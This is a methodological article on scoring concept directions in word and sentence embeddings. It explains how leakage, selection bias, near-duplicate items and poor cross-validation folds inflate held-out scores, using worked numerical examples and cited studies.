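# Scoring concept directions in word and sentence embeddings: leakage, selection bias and held-out protocols

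## What a concept direction is and how it is scored

Language models, and many simpler programs, represent a word, sentence or other item as a list of numbers called an embedding. They learn these numbers from large bodies of text, and items that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. The underlying idea, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis, is that two expressions are alike in meaning to the extent that they occur in the same surroundings. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, each item is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions where related words cluster together, as *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes.

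A concept direction is a line through an embedding space that should run from less to more of some concept, such as from small to large or from not sweet to sweet. A researcher places items on the line and compares their positions with labels for the same items that come from outside the embeddings, such as people's ratings, yes-or-no classifications or laboratory values. Good agreement counts as evidence that the embeddings carry information about the concept.

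That evidence is weaker when the same items both define the direction and test it, because the agreement then tends to be higher than it would be on new items. The standard remedy is to define the direction on some items and score it on others, but there are several ways to get this wrong.

The distance between two points gives only one overall measure of similarity. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are fairly close in size, less close in intelligence, and far apart in how dangerous they are to people. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method of that name, which uses a line to measure one property at a time.

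### Six words in two dimensions

Suppose six food words have embeddings of two numbers each. Someone has rated each food's sweetness from 0 to 5 and labelled the three highest-rated words "sweet". All the numbers are invented.

| Word | Embedding | Rating | Group | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honey | (7, 4) | 5 | sweet | 8.0 |
| cake | (5, 6) | 4 | sweet | 7.6 |
| melon | (3, 2) | 3 | sweet | 3.6 |
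| milk | (4, 3) | 2 | not sweet | 5.0 |
| bread | (0, 1) | 1 | not sweet | 0.6 |
| garlic | (−1, −1) | 0 | not sweet | −1.4 |

A group's centroid is the average of its embeddings. Here the sweet group's centroid is (5, 4) and the other group's is (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (4, 3), an arrow of length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the concept direction, (0.8, 0.6), an arrow of length one.

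An item's projection is its position along the direction. It is the sum of the products of the item's coordinates and the matching coordinates of the unit-length direction (the "dot product"). For honey this is 7 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 8.0. The last column lists the projections, which rank the items in the same order as the ratings, except that milk lands above melon.

### Ways to build a direction

The recipe just used is the difference of means. In symbols, with m₊ and m₋ for the two centroids,

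v = m₊ − m₋,  u = v / ‖v‖,  projection of x = x · u

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. All it takes from the labels is which group each item belongs to.

When labels come in grades, researchers often average only the two extreme groups, called poles. Radzikowski and Chen (2026) did this in *Epicure* with embeddings of 1,032 food ingredients, trained on recipes and food chemistry. A language model had graded each ingredient's umami (savoury) taste on five levels from "none" to "very high", and their umami direction runs from the average embedding of the lowest level to that of the highest. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) did the same with sentences in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* and called the method concept vector projection. Their poles were sentences that readers rated 7 or higher and 3 or lower for sentiment.

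The method assumes, as Lyngbaek and colleagues acknowledge, that averaging many sentences cancels everything except sentiment, as if the rest were random noise. This is reasonable for differences that are random. But if the positive sentences came mostly from hymns and the negative ones mostly from novels, the direction would also include the difference between hymns and novels.

Pairs of items that differ mainly in the concept give some protection against this. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) uses ten such pairs for gender, among them she–he, woman–man and Mary–John. Write dᵢ for the difference between the two embeddings of pair i. The simplest summary is the average of the dᵢ, and this turns out to be the difference of means again, since averaging differences and subtracting averages give the same answer. The 2016 paper instead takes the leading direction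 (the first principal component), which is the unit-length u that maximises

Σ (dᵢ · u)²

The concept direction is the line along which the ten differences, squared and added together, are largest. It accounted for most of their variation. To construct it, the researcher has to know which items belong together. Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so the researcher has to use the labels again to decide which end of the line is which.

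A third approach trains a linear classifier and keeps its weights. Logistic regression, for example, models the chance that an item is positive as

P(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

and picks the weights w and the constant b that make the known labels most probable. The direction is w / ‖w‖. A support vector machine looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups, and the direction is the line at right angles to that boundary. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses both to look for a "truth direction" in language models, alongside the difference of means, which appears there as "mass-mean" probing, the name that Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave it.

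A classifier uses more of the information in the labels than a difference of means does. It adjusts every weight to separate the groups, so it can also use features that merely correlate with the concept. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the example of French text that is mostly about men. A classifier for French could use maleness to identify the language, whereas a pair such as "king" and "roi" holds gender fixed. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, fit a direction to the ratings themselves rather than to group labels, so that each word's projection is as close as possible to a rescaled version of its rating.

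These constructions are more similar than they look. The research group EleutherAI proved that, under the usual measures of classifier error, any linear classifier that beats a constant guess has a weight vector less than 90 degrees from the difference of means. But the angle can still be large, so two directions for one concept can rank the same items quite differently.

### Three scores

Spearman correlation suits labels that have an order. It replaces the projections and the labels by their ranks and measures how well the ranks match. Without ties, the formula is

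ρ = 1 − 6 ΣD² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and D is the gap between an item's two ranks. The score runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no tendency) to 1 (same order). In the six-word example milk and melon are each one place off, so ρ = 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94.

Radzikowski and Chen report a score of 0.50 for umami. Ingredients with more umami tend to lie further along the line, but there are many exceptions. If grades and projections followed a joint bell curve, a score of 0.50 would mean that two random ingredients would be in the right order about two times in three, compared with one time in two by guessing. Several of the studies below instead use Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

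Cohen's d suits two groups. It is the gap between the groups' average projections, divided by the typical spread within a group:

d = (average of positives − average of negatives) / pooled standard deviation

In the example, the averages are 6.4 and 1.4 and the pooled standard deviation is about 2.9, so d is about 1.7. Radzikowski and Chen report a d of 0.91 when they compare ingredients that the language model labelled notably bitter with all the others. This means the average bitter ingredient lies about nine tenths of a standard deviation further along the line than the average non-bitter one. If both groups were bell-shaped with equal spread, roughly 82% of the bitter ingredients would lie beyond the non-bitter average.

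AUC, short for "area under the curve", also compares two groups. It is the chance that a random positive item outranks a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 means that the groups do not overlap. The six words make nine sweet–unsweet pairs, and only melon and milk are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. On the same bell-curve assumption, the d of 0.91 for bitterness corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74, so a bitter ingredient outranks a non-bitter one about three times in four. AUC and Spearman depend only on order, so stretching part of the line doesn't change them, but a few extreme items can change Cohen's d considerably.

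### Who uses concept directions

Much of the work concerns word meaning and stereotypes. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) placed up to about 103,000 English words and phrases on a female–male direction in each of 12 language models, and compared the positions with people's ratings of how concrete each term is. More masculine terms were more abstract in all 12 models, though the correlation was small (average r = −0.174). In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, published in *Nature*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) compared positions on a gender direction and an age direction. Across words for social categories in GPT-2 Large, terms closer to the male end were also closer to the older end (r = 0.87). *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition*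 (2025) uses the share of women in each occupation as the label. Across occupations between 1900 and 1998, this share correlated with an embedding-based measure of female stereotypes at r = 0.364.

Psychologists use directions to measure states of mind from text. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) builds directions from opposed words such as "happy" and "sad", or from questionnaire items such as "I felt depressed", and projects onto them what 145 people wrote about their past two weeks. The scores correlated with clinical questionnaires at up to r = 0.87 for depression, but this is the highest value from a study that tried several directions, questionnaires and answer formats. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (Deng and Li, 2026) uses posts by 177,829 users of a Chinese fitness app. Its direction for goal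 commitment runs from words like "quit" and "abandon" to words like "persist", and the study tests whether scores of this kind predict how long people exercise afterwards.

Literary scholars want sentiment scores that vary smoothly over a story, which classifiers with only three possible outputs do not supply. The projections of Lyngbaek and colleagues correlated at 0.66 with readers' ratings of poems, prose, fairy tales and hymns, while the readers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.63. In a follow-up, *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) applied the direction to modern Facebook posts, where it reached 0.66, compared with 0.68 for a direction made from the posts themselves.

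The same arithmetic works on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", each of which is the mean of activations associated with a character trait minus the mean of activations that are not. Developers can use them to monitor, strengthen or suppress the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) builds one for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B by averaging the activation differences between paired altruistic and non-altruistic responses.

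### Seed words, labelled items and two sources of inflation

Some of these directions are built from separate words, called seed words, rather than from the items they rank. For size, Grand and colleagues averaged the differences between the seed words "large", "big", "huge" and "small", "little", "tiny". They then projected 34 animals onto this direction and compared the result with the ratings of 25 people. Neither the animals nor the ratings were used to build the direction, so the correlation is already a test on new items. The same is true of the she–he direction in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, which correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' judgements of which occupations are stereotypically male or female.

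Other directions come from the labelled items themselves, as in the six-word example and in Radzikowski and Chen's study. Only these directions can be scored on items that helped define them. Sometimes only part of the test set is reused. The umami direction is defined by the ingredients at the two poles, and its score counts them along with the ingredients of low, moderate or high umami. To avoid reuse, Lyngbaek and colleagues set aside 204 positive and 168 negative sentences to define their direction and assigned the rest to the test set. However, the Danish and English sets for which they report scores have 2,800 and 3,500 sentences, which adds up to the whole corpus, so the test may have included some of those 372 sentences. Erk and Apidianaki avoid reuse by cross-validating their fitted directions, repeatedly fitting on some of the words and testing on the others.

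Leakage occurs when information about the test items reaches whatever is being tested. The bitterness direction has this problem because it was fitted using every ingredient's embedding and label, and the d of 0.91 measures how well it separates those same ingredients. Radzikowski and Chen acknowledge this, and their d falls to 0.58 when they score only ingredients that were not used to fit the direction.

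Selection bias is the inflation in a score that comes from trying several options on the same items and reporting the best. Qwen 2.5-7B has 28 layers, or stages of processing, and each yields its own altruism direction. *Persona Vectors in Games* concentrates on layer 20, citing its "stable and interpretable effects" and earlier findings about later layers. If a researcher instead scored all 28 directions on one set of labelled responses and published the highest score, part of that layer's lead would be luck with those particular responses, even if every direction came from other data. Building directions from seed words doesn't prevent this bias, because a researcher can try ten lists and keep the one that agrees best with the ratings.

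Strictly speaking, choosing the best candidate by its test score is also a kind of leakage, because the test labels influence the choice. But it needs a different fix. Removing the test items from the centroids stops their labels from shaping the direction, while avoiding selection bias requires making the choice on other data. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) does both by building its sentiment direction from training labels only and choosing a layer beforehand, in a separate check on emotions.

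## Why a direction scores too well on the items that defined it

In the six-word example, honey supplies a third of the sweet centroid, so anything peculiar to honey's embedding, related to sweetness or not, moves that centroid a third as far in the same direction. This tilts the concept direction towards honey, and honey tends to fall nearer the sweet end than it would on a direction made from other words. Bread belongs to the centroid that we subtract, so the concept direction tilts away from bread, which tends to fall nearer the unsweet end. Each of the six words tends to shift towards its own side in this way, and would do so even if the embeddings held no information about sweetness.

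### How strong the pull is

Suppose the labelled items are a random sample from a larger population, such as all sweet foods and all unsweet ones. Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the centroids of the two populations, which nobody observes, and δ = μ₊ − μ₋ for the true difference between them. A sweet food's embedding is then xᵢ = μ₊ + εᵢ, where the deviation εᵢ holds everything particular to that food. The researcher's direction v = m₊ − m₋ comes from the sample centroids. With n₁ foods in the sweet group, m₊ contains the term εᵢ/n₁. Projecting the same food onto v therefore multiplies its deviation by itself:

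εᵢ · εᵢ / n₁ = ‖εᵢ‖² / n₁

A squared length is never negative, so this term always moves the food towards the sweet end. For each of the n₀ unsweet foods, the term is −‖εᵢ‖² / n₀, which moves the food the other way. The products of different foods' deviations are positive about as often as negative, so they average out to zero. They are also small compared with the squared lengths in a space of many dimensions, because two random vectors there are nearly at right angles.

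The average size of the effect depends on the within-group covariance Σ, a table of how the deviations vary, and vary together, across the dimensions. Its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances of all the dimensions, and it equals the average of ‖εᵢ‖². The self-contribution thus raises the average sweet food by tr Σ / n₁ and lowers the average unsweet food by tr Σ / n₀. Together these widen the gap between the groups by c · tr Σ, where

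c = 1/n₁ + 1/n₀

A food that had no part in the centroids gets no such help.

### The inflation factor

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) show in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* that, on the unit-length direction, the in-sample gap between the two groups' average projections is exactly ‖v‖, the distance between the two sample centroids. For the six words, the gap and the distance were both 5. Because two sample centroids almost never coincide, there will be a gap whatever the labels mean.

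Sampling noise makes the arrow longer on average. Its expected squared length is

E‖v‖² = ‖δ‖² + c · tr Σ

The last term is the total variance of the estimated direction. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that this variance is tr Σ / N when one group is fixed and the other is a random sample of N items. When both groups are random samples, their variances add, which gives c · tr Σ.

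New items don't benefit from the extra length. Their groups differ by δ on average, so their expected gap along the same line is δ · v / ‖v‖. Since v equals δ on average, δ · v is about ‖δ‖². Dividing the in-sample gap by the held-out gap gives the inflation factor:

‖v‖² / (δ · v) ≈ 1 + c · tr Σ / ‖δ‖²

The same factor applies to Cohen's d, because d divides both gaps by the within-group spread along the same line. It doesn't apply to AUC or correlations, which cannot exceed 1 and so cannot increase as much.

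In the formula, the smaller group largely determines how much the score is inflated. Ten sweet foods and 390 unsweet ones give c = 0.103, slightly worse than 20 of each, despite ten times as many foods in total. A direction between two small poles has the same problem because each pole item strongly shifts its own projection toward its pole, though including the items between the poles in the score dilutes the effect.

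We can estimate the factor without holding anything out. To get tr Σ, add up the squared distances of the items from their own group's centroid and divide by the number of items minus two. For the six words this is 38/4 = 9.5. With c = 2/3, the noise term is 6.3. Subtracting it from ‖v‖² = 25 leaves about 18.7 as the estimate of ‖δ‖², so the factor is 25/18.7, or 1.34. On new foods we should expect a gap nearer 3.7 than 5, even though the space has only two dimensions. (If one group is much more spread out than the other, tr Σ should be estimated separately for each and divided by that group's own size.)

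Sentence embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a small variance in each can add up to a large total. Here is an invented example with 20 positive and 20 negative sentences, tr Σ = 0.6 and ‖v‖² = 0.08:

c · tr Σ = 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
estimated ‖δ‖² = 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02
inflation factor = 0.08 / 0.02 = 4

Three quarters of the arrow's squared length is noise. With 400 sentences per group and the same δ, c · tr Σ falls to 0.003 and the factor falls to 0.023/0.02 = 1.15.

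The estimate is rough in small samples. If the noise in this example were equal in 60 dimensions, the standard error of the estimated ‖δ‖² would be about 0.014. Within one standard error of the estimate, the factor ranges from 2.4 to 13. For a faint concept the subtraction can give a negative number, in which case the data do not show that the groups differ.

Another way to remove the noise is to split each group in half at random, compute one difference of means from each half, and take the dot product of the two differences. No item is multiplied by itself, so the result equals ‖δ‖² on average. Hai and Li (2026) use this idea in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* to measure how strongly language models separate demographic groups. The subtraction above also removes every product of an item with itself, though this is visible only in the algebra.

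Noise also rotates the estimated direction away from the true one. The cosine of the angle between them is roughly one over the square root of the inflation factor. A factor of 4 gives a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, and a factor of 1.15 gives an angle of about 21 degrees.

The true direction for a real model is unknown, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) approximates it with a steering vector, a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The study builds this vector from 500 pairs of activations in layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and compares it with vectors from smaller random subsets of those pairs, 25 per size. The cosine generally rises with the number of pairs, at rates that vary notably between datasets. We would expect the rates to vary, since both tr Σ and δ depend on the concept and the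 texts. But the subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector, so they share its noise and the cosine has to reach 1 at 500. The vectors from smaller subsets must therefore agree with the true direction somewhat less than these cosines suggest.

### What meaningless labels score

Suppose now that the labels are coin flips, so that δ is zero. The held-out d is then zero on average, but the in-sample d is about

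d ≈ √(c × effective dimension)

where

effective dimension = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

The effective dimension is the number of equally strong independent directions that would match the embeddings' spread. For example, three independent directions with variances 4, 1 and 1 give 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2. The result is less than three because the first direction has most of the variance. Neuroscientists and physicists call this number the participation ratio.

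When δ is zero, the squared length of v is about c · tr Σ, and the variance of the unnormalized projections onto v is about c · tr(Σ²). Dividing the squared length by the square root of that variance gives the formula.

With an effective dimension of 50 and 20 items per group, meaningless labels give a d of about 2.2. If the projections are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUC of 0.94, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence of an excellent direction. With 400 items per group, d falls to 0.5 and the AUC to 0.64.

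| Items per group | Noise-only d at effective dimension 16 | At 50 | At 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 400 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Wei and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. They drew two samples of 50 points each from the same bell-shaped distribution in 1,000 dimensions and fitted a linear classifier related to the support vector machine. The two samples looked very well separated along the classifier's direction. When they shuffled the labels and fitted the classifier again, the new groups looked just as separate. For a difference of means, the formula predicts a d of 6.3 here. A later section explains a significance test based on this kind of shuffling.

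Hai and Li measured the separation of two groups after rescaling the space so that all directions have equal variance, which raises the effective dimension to the full number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, 300 items and no true separation, their ordinary estimate was 3.24. If the items divide equally between the groups, c is 1/75 and the formula gives √(768/75) = 3.2. Their split-half estimate was 0.50, much closer to the true value of zero.

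The effective dimension of real embeddings can be far below the number of coordinates. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) measured effective dimensions of 15.7, 16.6 and 16.3 for three sentence-embedding models with 384, 768 and 1,024 coordinates, respectively. At an effective dimension of about 16, the formula gives a d of about 1.3 from noise alone with 20 items per group. I would not assume the same effective dimension for other texts.

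In their data, 17 or 18 directions hold 95% of the variance, which is an unusually sharp cut-off. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a number of directions equal to the effective dimension typically explains only 70–80%. The effective dimension also depends on the texts, and the formula needs the spread within the labelled groups, which can differ from the spread of general prose.

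Measuring it on a small set of items brings a bias of its own. Chun and colleagues show that the plain estimate comes out too low, approximately according to

1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of items) + 1/(true value)

when the researcher can see all the model's dimensions. With 40 texts and a true effective dimension of 50, the estimate would be about 22, and the predicted noise-only d would be 1.5 instead of 2.2. The researcher would then underestimate how well meaningless labels can score. The cause is again that items multiply themselves, and Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over products of different items. They tested the correction on Llama 3's representations of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the plain estimate was far too low, while the corrected one stayed close to its full-sample value.

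### Classifiers that can separate any labels

A linear classifier has more freedom than a difference of means, and with enough dimensions it can fit any labels perfectly.

A direction can separate a small set of items well even if their labels are arbitrary. For example, a straight line can separate three points in a plane under any of their 2³ = 8 possible labellings, unless the points lie on one line. For the four corners of a square, a line works for 14 of the 16 labellings. The exceptions are the two in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

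Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 extends this to any number of points and dimensions. Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way, and in both ways if some separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that extend in both ways is the count for the old points in a space with one dimension fewer. Adding a fourth point in the plane therefore gives 8 + 6 = 14 separable labellings, where 6 is the count for three points on a line.

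Repeating the step gives the share of all labellings of N points in p dimensions that a linear classifier with an adjustable threshold can separate:

share = (1 / 2^(N−1)) × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to p

For N texts in p dimensions, the share of labellings that are separable equals the chance of getting at most p heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. In 1,024 dimensions, any labelling of up to 1,025 texts is separable, because 1,024 tosses cannot produce more than 1,024 heads. At 2,050 texts the share is exactly half. It falls abruptly around that point, from more than 99.9% at 1,900 texts to less than 0.1% at 2,200.

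The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no flat boundary passes through more than p of them. Two identical texts with different labels violate this assumption and cannot be separated. Apart from such cases, a perfect in-sample AUC for a thousand texts in 1,024 dimensions is no evidence that the embeddings encode the concept.

Perfect separation of the training texts is also weak evidence that a direction will work on new ones. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) called a new item ambiguous if one boundary that fits all the training labels puts it on the positive side and another puts it on the negative side. By his formula, if 2,050 randomly labelled texts in 1,024 dimensions happen to be separable, a new text is ambiguous about 96% of the time. Cover noted that he had left out two things that can help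 in practice: items of one category tend to cluster, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the groups.

Cover's count depends on the full number of dimensions, including those along which the embeddings barely vary, because an unrestricted classifier can put very large weights on them. A difference of means cannot do this, so its noise depends on the effective dimension. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they fit a classifier, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

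### Double dipping

Items can also influence a test if they were used earlier to choose what to measure. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed this in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), first with brain scans and then with pure noise. They called the error "double dipping".

In their experiment, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers tested whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region, revealed the category of the object and the task. They first used all the scanning runs to select voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain, that responded differently to any two conditions at p < 0.001. They split the data only after this selection, using odd runs for training and even runs for testing. For each pair of conditions, they gave a test pattern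 the label of the more similar training pattern, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Accuracy was above 90% for both category and task. The researchers replaced the scans with random numbers from a bell curve and got equivalent results. The odd and even runs were cleanly split, but the selection had favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree across the two halves. When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real scans, task accuracy also dropped to chance, while category accuracy dropped to about 75% and remained significant. The original task result was therefore entirely an artefact, while the category result was real but exaggerated, and this difference was not visible in the original scores.

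A second simulation shows a milder form of this bias. The researchers created a region that responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. They located it by finding voxels that responded more to A than to D, correcting properly for multiple tests, and then compared A with B on the same data. The comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, even though the true difference was zero.

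Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe selection as a crude form of weighting, in which every voxel gets a weight of 0 or 1. The equivalent mistake with embeddings would be to use all the items to choose the 50 dimensions that correlate best with the labels, and then split the items into training and test sets. In their own field, 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since the distortion may often be small or may not affect the main claim. They knew of no case in systems neuroscience where someone had trained and tested a classifier on identical data, which they considered the most extreme form of the mistake.

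### What the held-out score estimates

A held-out score estimates how well this particular estimated direction works on new items. The true direction would usually do better, because the estimated one also contains noise. The invented sentences show both effects. Suppose the noise is equal in 60 dimensions, so that the spread along any line is 0.1:

| | 20 sentences per group | 400 sentences per group |
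|---|---|---|
| In-sample d (AUC) | 2.8 (0.98) | 1.5 (0.86) |
| Held-out d (AUC) | 0.7 (0.69) | 1.3 (0.82) |
| d of the true direction (AUC) | 1.4 (0.84) | 1.4 (0.84) |

With 20 sentences per group, the in-sample d is twice the true value and the held-out d is half of it. As the groups grow, the in-sample d falls towards the true value and the held-out d rises towards it. Shrinkage, the in-sample score minus the held-out score, therefore reflects both an in-sample score that is too high and a direction that is worse than it could be. The drop in the bitterness score in the food-ingredient study is an example of this shrinkage.

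The held-out value is the one to use for scoring new texts, since no one can use the true direction. It is also a conservative estimate of how strongly the embeddings encode the concept, so a low value from 20 items per group is only weak evidence that they don't encode it.

When the noise is equal in all dimensions, we can recover the true d. The in-sample d is ‖v‖ divided by the spread, and the held-out d is about ‖δ‖²/‖v‖ divided by the spread. Multiplying them cancels ‖v‖, so that

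true d ≈ √(in-sample d × held-out d)

This is the geometric mean of the two scores. In the table, √(2.8 × 0.7) = 1.4.

The assumption of equal noise often fails. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, examined nineteen text encoders and classed nine as crowded, meaning that a single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. Most of the crowded encoders were plain language models, while most of those fine-tuned for comparing texts were well spread. But even a well-spread encoder can have quite unequal noise, because the 1% cutoff is far above an equal share, which would be 0.13% in a space of 768 dimensions.

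Unequal noise can make the geometric mean badly wrong. A variant of the invented example still has 20 sentences per group, but half of the variance is in one dimension, the rest is spread over 300 others, and the concept lies entirely among those 300. The true direction has no component in the noisy dimension, and its d is about 4.5. The estimated direction picks up some of that dimension by chance, and its in-sample and held-out values are typically around 1 and 0.3. Their geometric mean is below 0.6, and even the in-sample score is below the true direction's d. If the concept instead lies along the noisiest dimension, the geometric mean is too high.

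## Splitting the items into folds

Labelled items are usually scarce. Setting aside a fifth of 40 sentences leaves only eight to test, so the held-out score depends heavily on which eight they are. Cross-validation avoids this by using every item as a test item once:

1. Decide which items are related, and put related items into one group.
2. Deal the groups at random into k parts of similar size, called folds, so that each has a similar mix of labels.
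3. Set one fold aside. Use only the other folds to define the direction and to make any other choice that depends on the data.
4. Project the items in the fold that was set aside onto this direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other folds.

At the end, every item has a position on a direction that it did not help to define. Researchers often skip the first step and assign items to folds one at a time. If some items are nearly identical, this brings back much of the inflation that the split should remove.

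### Why related items must stay together

Holding out a positive item removes its self-contribution, ‖ε‖²/n₁, where ε is the item's deviation from its group's true centroid. But suppose that the training set still contains a near-copy of it with the same label. If i is the near-copy and j is the test item, the projection of j now includes

εᵢ · εⱼ / n₁ ≈ r ‖εⱼ‖² / n₁

where r is the cosine of the angle between the two deviations. It is close to 0 for unrelated items. With r = 0.9, the test item gets 90% of the help it would have had from defining the direction itself.

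Take the invented example with 20 positive and 20 negative sentences, where tr Σ = 0.6 and ‖δ‖² = 0.02, and suppose that each sentence has one near-copy with the same label and r = 0.9. With five random folds, 16 sentences per group define the direction, and a test sentence's near-copy is among them about four times in five. Before we divide by the length of v, the held-out gap between the groups should be 0.02. The near-copies add

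0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × (1/16 + 1/16) = 0.054

so the gap comes out at 0.074, nearly four times too large. Changing the number of folds doesn't help. With fewer folds, the near-copy is in the training set less often, but it is then one of fewer items there and counts for more.

| Related items | What they share | Group them by |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of one word (dog, dogs, Dog) | Most of their meaning and contexts | Dictionary form, or lemma |
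| Near-duplicates and paraphrases | Content, and often wording | The text they derive from |
| Minimal pairs, such as two sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" | Everything but the concept | Pair |
| Sentences from one template | Most of their wording | Template |
| Texts by one author | Style and favourite subjects | Author |
| Texts on one topic or person | Vocabulary and facts | Topic or person |

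*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sentences with similar words but different meanings get similarity scores that are too high at every layer of the models tested. Training a model specifically to produce embeddings reduced the effect but did not remove it. We should therefore expect minimal pairs and sentences built from the same template to have nearly identical embeddings at every layer.

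How broadly to group the items depends on what the direction is for. A researcher who wants to score new poems by the same poets can split each poet's poems across several folds. If the poets will be new too, all of a poet's poems have to stay in one fold. Otherwise, when most of a poet's poems have the same label, the direction can score well by distinguishing between poets, even if it doesn't capture the concept.

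Items can be related in two ways at once, for example by template and by author. The safe rule is to join any two items that share either, but this can chain nearly everything into one group, and the researcher then has to decide which relation matters more. Unlabelled duplicates are easiest to find by looking up each item's nearest neighbour in the embedding space. (The food-ingredient data, which a later section checks, has duplicates in its raw list.)

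### When leakage lowers the score

The two halves of a minimal pair have opposite labels. If the positive half is in the test fold and the negative half is in the training set, the test item's near-copy is part of the centroid that we subtract. It adds −r‖ε‖²/n₀ to the test item's score, where n₀ is the size of the negative group, and so pushes the item towards the negative end. With the same numbers as before, the held-out gap becomes 0.02 − 0.054 = −0.034. The positive sentences now score below the negative ones, even though the embeddings contain the concept.

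In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a logistic regression on activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect whether a passage contradicts what the model has learned. The 852 rows of data came in pairs, each with one question and two versions of a passage, one of which had a false answer swapped in. A random split by row often put the two versions on opposite sides, and held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. When Yen split by example instead, which kept each pair together, accuracy at layer 8 rose to 0.56, and the best layer reached about 0.88.

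The 0.56 suggests that layer 8 contains little information about the conflict, so little could outweigh the effect of the near-copies. That effect was large enough that reversing every prediction on the leaky split would have given an accuracy of about 76%. Yen concludes that accuracy on such a split should not be used to choose a layer.

Keeping pairs whole also gives a better direction. If both halves of a pair are in the training set, what they share cancels when we subtract one centroid from the other. If only one half is there, the shared part stays in the direction as noise.

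A data set can contain both related items with the same label, such as paraphrases, and related items with opposite labels, such as minimal pairs. Their effects on the score can partly cancel, so the score can look plausible even when the split leaks.

### What regrouping changed in two studies

In their study of bias probes, Hai and Li kept all the sentences from one context in the same fold. They built 340 contexts, such as a sentence frame with a particular profession, and wrote each in two versions that differ only in a demographic word. They then repeated the analysis with random folds in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large. Random folds raised the AUC by at most 0.011 when 30% of the sentences named a demographic group. When all of them did, the AUC was already close to 1 with grouped folds, so it had little room to rise.

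Hai and Li attribute the small effect to their design. Every context occurs with both labels, so recognising the context does not reveal the label. The groups were also very far apart, so near-copies had little influence, though they could affect a fainter concept more. Hai and Li still recommend grouping for natural texts, which lack this balance. They also suggest using the difference between random and grouped folds as a quick measure of leakage.

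Their grouping still lets the same words appear in training and test folds, because all 340 contexts use the same eight pairs of demographic words. The near-perfect AUC therefore shows that a direction detects familiar words in new contexts. Testing whether it also detects a demographic group from unfamiliar words would require grouping by word.

Duplicates make scores look more precise than they are, even when they share a fold, because they add rows without adding evidence. In a test on pure noise, Hai and Li drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, so some appeared more than once. The AUCs varied 1.92 times as much as the standard formula for independent items predicts, compared with at most 1.31 times in settings without repeats. The simplest fix is to keep one copy of each sentence.

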